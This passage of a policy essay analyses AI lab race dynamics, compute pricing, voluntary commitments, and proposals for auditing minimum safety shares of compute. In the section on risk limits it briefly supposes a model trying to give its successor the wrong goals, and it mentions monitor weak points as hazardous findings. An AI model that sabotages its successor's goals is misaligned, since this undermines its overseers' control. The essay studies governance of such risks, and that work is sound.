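- Let the rival launch: −0.4 × 200 = −80

The lab launches despite an expected loss of 30 because it would expect to lose 50 more if the rival went first. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 400 instead, the expected losses would be 110 and 160, still 50 apart. The loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever lab launches first, so it doesn't affect the lab's choice. In this example, a lab wants to launch first once the prize exceeds about 17. A planner who counted both labs' losses would wait until the prize reached about 283.

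A lab that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives the rival only a 50 per cent chance of launching safely, it would expect to lose 100 by letting the rival go first, and to do 70 better by launching instead.

The harm from a catastrophe drops out of the comparison only because the rival launches at once if the lab holds back. Suppose instead that holding back gave both labs another year, that the chance of a safe launch rose to 80 per cent in that time, and that each lab then had an even chance of launching first. A lab that waited would expect −5, which is better than −30, and a larger catastrophe would make waiting more attractive. So the argument applies to a lab that is sure its rival is about to launch, and labs are rarely sure of this. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country can influence whether its opponent races, and that racing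 makes the opponent more likely to do so.

### When labs can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a lab can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both labs stay at or below it. If either goes above it, both face a hazard that continues even if they then stop.

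Suppose a lab racing at full speed adds 20 per cent a year to its own profits and takes 10 per cent a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both labs race, each one's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than if both kept pace with safety. A lab whose rival is already racing adds 10 points to its own annual growth by racing too.

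| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What the labs can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Racing only |
| 5 to 10 per cent | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10 per cent | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, both labs would be better off if both kept pace with safety, but neither gains by slowing down if the other is sure to race. They need confidence in each other there more than a change in payoffs.

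Labs already above the threshold may pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short. With a 9 per cent hazard and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, two equally capable labs would pause if safety could catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting while the danger continued.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two cut-offs in the table would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. But this doesn't always end the race, because faster safety research also keeps a racing lab closer to the threshold. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, labs then have less to fear from racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain stable in this case even if safety advances almost as fast as the labs can.

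Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a lab can build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a 6 per cent hazard, labs can keep to the safe pace as long as new models stay hidden for no more than about ten months. With a 5.5 per cent hazard, the limit falls to about five months. Revealing progress on internal models before release would therefore help most where the case for restraint is weakest.

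The apparent contradiction with *Racing to the Precipice* comes from a difference in what teams learn about their rivals. In that model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, whereas here labs see what their rivals do and can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is irreversible and a lab may suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low, both labs race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to the end, and if it is high, two rational labs will very probably stop. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each lab is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused, which is consistent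 with labs lacking assurance about each other.

### The price of compute

Making compute more expensive slows all labs down, but they may cut safety research as well as capability research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out which effect is larger. Labs buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe.

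Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1. If each 1 per cent gain in performance worsens those odds by 1.5 per cent, doubling both kinds of spending lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1. More expensive compute, by reducing spending on both, would then make disaster less likely. If each gain worsens the odds by only 0.5 per cent, doubling both raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1, and more expensive compute would make disaster more likely. Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI, so a tax on chips meant only to improve safety could instead reduce it.

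The effects of subsidies are also hard to predict. A small discount for one lab can raise the risk because its rival cuts corners to keep up, even if the subsidised lab is somewhat more careful than its rival. A very large discount lowers the risk, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured lab can be careful without losing the race. But that result assumes a prize of fixed size. If better performance always earned more, the favoured lab would still have a reason to hurry. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims numerically over many settings instead of proving them.

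Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms. This suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them more resources. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that a government could lose power over an AI provider that became too big to fail, though it also notes that a decentralised market makes it harder to coordinate on safety.

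### Where the incentives are weaker

Labs don't want to die in a catastrophe they cause, but this doesn't always lead them to do safety research. In the two-lab example, they do none when the initial risk is 25 per cent, but spend a quarter of their budgets on it when the initial risk is 75 per cent. Ord argues in *AI races* that competition is unlikely to drive safety to very low levels, because all the labs would have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. The 25 per cent case shows that this argument holds only if the risk is large or the labs care about more than the prize.

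*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a test for a lab thinking of cutting safety. It should do so only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

Suppose a cut lowers the chance that the lab's AI is safe from 80 to 78 per cent, a relative fall of 2.5 per cent, and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, a relative rise of 4 per cent. The ratio of the fall to the rise is about 0.63. If the lab thinks a safe victory by its rival would be 70 per cent as good as its own, and the rival is equally careful, the relative loss is 0.3, which is below the ratio, so the lab should not cut. If the rival is only half as likely to be safe, the loss is 0.65, which is just above the ratio, so the lab should cut. The decision can therefore depend as much on the lab's view of its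 rival's character as on the technology.

Customers can also push labs towards safety. Jensen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to buy self-driving cars that perform well but aren't safe. Safety helps firms compete in such markets. But as with Zuckerberg's argument about AI agents, customer pressure works best for faults that customers can see.

The prize for winning may also be smaller than racers think. An article in Lawfare points out that rivals rapidly copy AI advances and AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. If the loser in the two-lab example received a third of the prize, each lab would raise its safety share from 25 to 34 per cent at the higher risk, and from zero to 9 per cent at the lower one. Some firms may even prefer to go second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes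 delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients* reasonably objects that labs compete for money in every round, not just for one final prize, and that a lab with nothing profitable to show investors can't hire a large research team. Small, frequent rewards for capability could keep up the pressure to race even if nobody believed in a decisive victory.

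### What one lab can do alone

Publishing safety results is one of the easiest ways for a lab to make everyone safer. Suppose that in the two-lab example, at the higher risk, each lab's findings protected both labs' models and the labs didn't duplicate each other's work.

| Who publishes safety findings | Safety shares | Risk of catastrophe | Expected profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 25% and 25% | 33% | 29.1 and 29.1 |
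| Lab A only | A 35%, B 0% | 22% | A 28.1, B 43.0 |
| Both labs | 20% and 20% | 17% | 37.1 and 37.1 |

If only A publishes, B stops doing safety research and relies on A's. The risk still falls by a third, and A loses only about 3 per cent of its expected profit. If both publish, each spends less on safety than before, yet the risk roughly halves. A lower safety share can therefore go with a lower risk, which a regulator who watched only the share would miss. The calculation assumes that the findings don't advance capabilities, so a lab should check whether its findings would do so before it publishes them.

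A lab loses more profit and reduces risk less if it raises its share unconditionally. If A committed to 42 per cent without publishing, B would hardly change its share. The risk would fall from 33 to about 24 per cent, and A would lose about 7 per cent of its expected profit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down too. The size of that response depends on how the contest works, and a lab shouldn't count on it.

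A conditional commitment is safer. Lab A can promise to give 42 per cent to safety as long as B does the same, and to return to 25 per cent if B doesn't. B then expects 32.1 if it matches A and 29.1 if it refuses. The promise works only if each lab can see what the other is doing and believes the other would carry out its threat. A lab can prepare by reporting its share and its internal progress before any rival makes an agreement.

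A leader can also use part of its lead to work on safety, but it can use that time only once. According to the AI Futures Project, cited by Gan, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. An individual lab may have much less time before another lab in the same country overtakes it.

### What needs a common rule

Voluntary promises get harder to keep as the number of labs grows, because one lab that stays out can gain from everyone else's restraint. Some remedies make sense only if they bind every lab. In Gan's model, racing labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can get ahead, but a lab that did this alone would give away its lead.

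Sharing the prize is another example. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits. With the launch figures above, the loser would have to receive about 47 per cent of the prize for the labs to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want. Few investors would accept that unless their competitors faced the same terms.

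*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a form of liability in which a lab deposits money before a launch and loses it if it launches without an independent safety certificate. To make the lab as cautious as the planner, the deposit would have to be twice each lab's loss from a catastrophe, and no lab could deposit that much if the catastrophe were extinction. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches.

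A deal among the labs would also leave out other people's losses. In the two-lab example, labs that cooperated perfectly would choose a safety share of 42 per cent, but the best share is 81 per cent when those losses are counted. Raising the share from 42 to 81 per cent takes a rule made by someone who answers to the people outside the labs.

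## Writing the share into a rule and auditing it

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the team never received that much. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, but has said it continues to uphold the commitment.

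It is unclear exactly what OpenAI had promised. One person told Fortune that the company never specified whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent each year. The pledge also covered only compute "secured so far", which fixed the amount while the company kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled every year until the end of 2025, so a fixed amount would have been a shrinking share of the total.

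| Safety's share of all compute, per cent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 units in total, spread over four years | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The reported 1 to 2 per cent falls short of both readings in the first year, and the team didn't last longer than that. But by the third year, OpenAI could have kept even the more generous version of its promise with 1.3 per cent of its compute. Without a yearly schedule, the company could also have said that most of the compute was still to come.

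### The shares people have proposed

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others called on companies and governments to spend a third of their R&D budgets on AI safety, as VentureBeat reported. In the 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, and argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well. The wording is also unclear, because Bengio and colleagues call a third "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if another third of the budget goes to something else. If all the rest goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities.

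Lifland and colleagues propose that the law require a lab to use at least 70 per cent of all its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for capability research. They would start the safety minimum near 5 per cent, so low that it wouldn't matter much if a lab spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rule was working. Anthropic's safety research already takes roughly 4 per cent of its compute spending, so this first step would require little extra compute, and having to publish the work would be the bigger change.

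Dean and Larsen propose limiting capability research instead. They estimate that capping it at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They want the freed compute to go to uses such as safety research and serving customers, but they don't set a minimum for safety.

The 25 per cent share that ptd proposes is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. The comparison shows that an industry can survive spending that much on safety, but not that the same share would make AI safe, since engineers already knew how to build most of the safety features that the money paid for.

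*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, proposes first specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its compute and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Because the paper sets no share for either, a lab could presumably comply by putting all the shifted resources into wider deployment and none into safety research.

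The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no share either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

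| Who | Share | Of what | How enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | At least a third for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budgets | A public call, with no penalty attached |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20 per cent | Compute secured by then | The company's word |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | 25 per cent for published safety research, starting near 5; 70 per cent for customers | All compute | Law, auditors inside the labs, and publication |
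| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | None fixed; resources move once a lab crosses a threshold | Compute and staff | Incentives, still to be designed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | – | Voluntary, with auditors the companies hire |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | At most 15 per cent for capability research | All compute | Public reports that an auditor checks |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25 per cent at a set capability score, then more | Compute | Company commitments or government pressure |

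These percentages aren't comparable until they refer to the same total. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative lab, research takes 68 per cent of all compute. If that lab gave safety a third of its research compute, safety would get about 23 per cent of all compute, slightly less than if the lab gave it a quarter of the total.

### Drafting the rule

A rule for one lab might read: *Each quarter, the company will use at least 10 per cent of all its compute for safety research, and will publish the results within six months. The minimum will rise to 25 per cent by the second quarter after any of its models, released or not, passes a stated capability score.* The numbers are only examples. The rule specifies the total from which the share is taken and the period over which it is measured, both of which the OpenAI pledge left vague.

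A minimum share of all compute is easier to check than a minimum share of research compute, because nobody has to decide which compute counts as research. The amount it requires also rises when customers use more compute, even if the lab's research stays the same. A minimum share of spending would include salaries, which is useful for research that needs few chips. If the share is of research alone, the rule should also set a minimum amount, because otherwise a lab could comply just by cutting capability research.

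The definitions of safety and capability research should depend on what the rule is for. A minimum for safety research needs a narrow definition of safety, so that mixed work such as training on human feedback doesn't fill the quota. Everyday monitoring shouldn't count towards it either. If the rule instead caps capability research, it needs a broad definition of that research. Dean and Larsen's test suits both kinds of rule because it counts all mixed work as capability research.

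The compliance period can be longer than the reporting period. If a lab reports every two weeks but has to meet the minimum on a quarterly average, it can run one large experiment without breaking the rule, and outsiders don't have to wait three months for an update.

Some exemptions are sensible. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the few most powerful systems and leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research alone. Each exemption should have a written reason and an end date, so that the lab has to justify it again when it expires.

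The starting point should be the same for every lab. Requiring labs to double their present share would take one lab from 2 to 4 per cent and another from 10 to 20, penalising the second for having been careful. One of Fist and colleagues' five criteria for good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

Finally, the rule has to specify what would change the share. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same rule, since sceptics expect the strict part never to apply. But a government or an outside evaluator has to measure those capabilities, including in unreleased models, preferably with some tests the labs haven't seen.

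A trigger can also come too late. ptd's proposal sets its trigger at a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. One forecast is that AI will outperform top human experts at almost everything when it reaches 210, and five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At the doubling time of about seven months that Fist and colleagues cite, a lab would have roughly seven months between the two scores. A safety team could use more chips in that time, but it couldn't train many new supervisors. ptd concedes that the proposal is not enough and defends it as a precedent. A schedule that started near 5 per cent now and rose in steps would set the same precedent and give labs time to hire.

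### Publication as the answer to relabelling

Once safety research has a guaranteed share, a lab has a reason to label capability research as safety research. A regulator will struggle to tell the difference, because the lab knows far more about its projects and many of them combine the two. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require the lab to publish what it does with its safety compute, rather than ask auditors to decide what counts as safety research. They credit the publication requirement to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

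Suppose a capability project costs 10 and would be worth 30 to the lab as a secret. If the lab has to publish results produced on safety compute, rivals can use them too, and the project's value to the lab might fall to 6. The lab would then lose 4 by running the project on safety compute, so it has no reason to do that. However, a safety method that protects the lab's own models is worth almost as much after publication as before.

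This works less well for a lab with far more chips than its rivals, which may profit most from a published method. Publication also doesn't stop capability findings from spreading. Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25 per cent for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute for capability research. Their rule leaves only 5 per cent for capability research, so the effective amount of that research would double.

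The main drawback of requiring a lab to publish all the code behind its safety experiments is that the research may become less relevant. The lab wouldn't want to use its best models or production software in those experiments, because rivals would learn how they worked. Researchers would end up studying older or simplified systems, so the lab could comply fully and still learn little about the model it was about to release. The most useful safety work probably needs models close to the dangerous ones.

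Lifland and colleagues suggest a compromise in which labs would publish by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the lab still published any capability progress.

Some safety findings, such as the weak points of a monitor or the results of tests on weapons knowledge, are dangerous to publish for other reasons. A rule could let a lab share these confidentially with the other frontier labs and the government instead. That would preserve most of the incentive against relabelling, which is unprofitable because rivals get the result.

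Lifland and colleagues also describe an alternative they think might work about as well. The lab would keep the research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the lab could gain by using any capability findings in its best models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum for those gains. This keeps the research relevant, but it relies on auditors to make the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

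### Counting the compute

Auditing a rule about compute requires records of how the compute was used. In the system that Dean and Larsen propose, a lab logs every workload in a database, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who ran it. For a research job, the lab also logs the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer use, it logs the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text feeds back into training. It also logs the transcript, unless it has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

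The lab then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion can change the result a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 30,000 hours on H100s, while everyone else uses 70,000 hours on chips that are two and a half times as fast. Safety researchers use 30 per cent of the hours but only about 15 per cent of the computing power.

Next, AI systems and people sort the workloads into capability research and everything else. The lab separately estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new machines it hasn't started using.

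Every two weeks or so, the lab publishes the totals, its method, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of the error, along with any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as non-capability research, chosen at random but with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked.

Even a sample of 30 projects would include at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time if a tenth of the compute in that class really belonged to capability research. If a fiftieth did, a single report would include one only about 45 per cent of the time, but a year of reports almost certainly would. Sampling helps only if readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description, so the auditor should be able to see its code.

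Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that auditors have to confirm that the lab uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. He argues that almost any rule for slowing AI needs these checks, including rules about which models may help with research. If he is right, labs and governments can start building the accounts before they agree on a share.

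Dean and Larsen doubt that their basic version would work if a rule put labs under strong pressure. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, it matters most when the share is small. A lab that reported using 5 per cent for capability research, as the strictest rule by Lifland and colleagues would require, might be using 11 per cent. Under the square-root formula that Gan uses, its progress would then be almost 50 per cent faster than the regulator believed. Under a 15 per cent cap, the same error would make progress about 18 per cent faster. A 5 per cent minimum for safety would be smaller than the error, so in the early stages auditors should pay more attention to the published research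 than to the total.

### Who does the checking

US law requires almost no public disclosure of how labs divide their compute. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish the breakdown voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for information about how companies manage risk. Dean and Larsen want penalties for false figures. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial reports or a dedicated regulation, where chief executives would have good reason to ensure their accuracy. Voluntary figures are a reasonable way to test the method, but a binding minimum can't rest on numbers that companies can misstate without penalty.

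The accord gives each lab until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a cheap and undemanding one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. A government could certify auditors, or assign them to labs instead of letting labs choose.

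Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises a different problem, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious objection to auditing whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing compute, because auditors can count chip-hours the same way whatever model is running. Classifying the work may still get harder as AI agents do more of it.

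Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that would make a slowdown verifiable and bind every company at once.

### A fixed share or a limit on risk

The share of compute a lab devotes to safety is only a proxy for how safe the lab is. A regulator could instead limit the risk itself, which Lifland and colleagues think would be the best system if governments could run it well. Several independent assessors with employee-level access to each lab would estimate the risk posed by the lab's plans for the coming period, and the lab would have to keep that risk below a set maximum.

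Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, allowing each lab an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 per cent a month. With three labs over 18 months, that adds up to a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. Aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour of operation. Lifland and colleagues admit that this is an enormous risk, but they accept it because their example assumes a 75 per cent risk at full speed.

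A risk limit rewards whatever makes a lab safer. If a lab caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, the best response would be to stop using that model, but a lab bound only by a 25 per cent safety share could keep using it. A risk limit also gives labs a reason to accept slower but safer designs, and lets them move faster when they can make a strong case that doing so is safe. Bengio and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits.

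The weakness is that nobody can measure the risk. Suppose three assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.8 and 4 per cent. The average is 1.7 per cent, so the lab fails. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.55 per cent and the lab would pass easily. Experience wouldn't settle who was right, because a lab that ran a 3 per cent risk every month would still have a 58 per cent chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe.

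This makes the choice of assessors very important, and both labs and governments will want to influence it. Lifland and colleagues worry that labs would pressure assessors to lower their estimates, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is harder to abuse because an auditor can recount the hours. Lifland and colleagues also note that a limit on near-term risk may give labs little reason to do research whose benefits come years later.

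That last problem is a good argument for having both a minimum share, which can protect long-term research, and a risk limit, which governs what labs do with dangerous models. The share can also come first, because auditors could check it before governments have competent risk assessors, and auditors and assessors need much of the same access.

Some proposals restrict the tools of research instead. Under a deployment lag, a lab could use only models above a certain age, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows progress immediately, while a lag slows it more in the long run, so the best policy might combine them. Neither guarantees any safety research, so each would still need a minimum safety share alongside it.

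### Signs that a share exists only on paper

A lab can report the right percentage while its safety research hardly changes. Each sign of this below also has an innocent explanation, but an auditor can usually find out which explanation is correct.

| What an outsider might notice | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The safety share jumps when the rule takes effect, but the team and its list of projects stay the same | Experiments were waiting for chips | Whether waiting times fell |
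| Safety compute rises for a year and published results don't | The projects are long | Interim results and plans |
| Many projects use the exemption from publishing | The findings are hazardous | The auditor's record of each exemption |
| Results from safety projects often appear as selling points for new models | Unexpected spillovers | Why each project began, and who asked for it |
| The lab changes its definitions or its total between reports | It has corrected a mistake | The old figures, recalculated under the new method |
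| Safety findings never change a training run or delay a release | The team found no serious faults | Which decisions the team took part in, and what it advised |

The last sign deserves the most weight because a safety team can have plenty of compute and still have little influence on the work. The ethics scholars funded by the Human Genome Project had similarly little influence.

Safety researchers are best placed to notice a problem because they know whether they get chips when they ask for them and whether anyone acts on their findings. In OpenAI's case, the public learned about the refused requests from anonymous sources after the team had disbanded. If the pledge had included an auditor to whom researchers could report each refusal without risking their jobs, the shortfall might have come out while the team could still use the compute.
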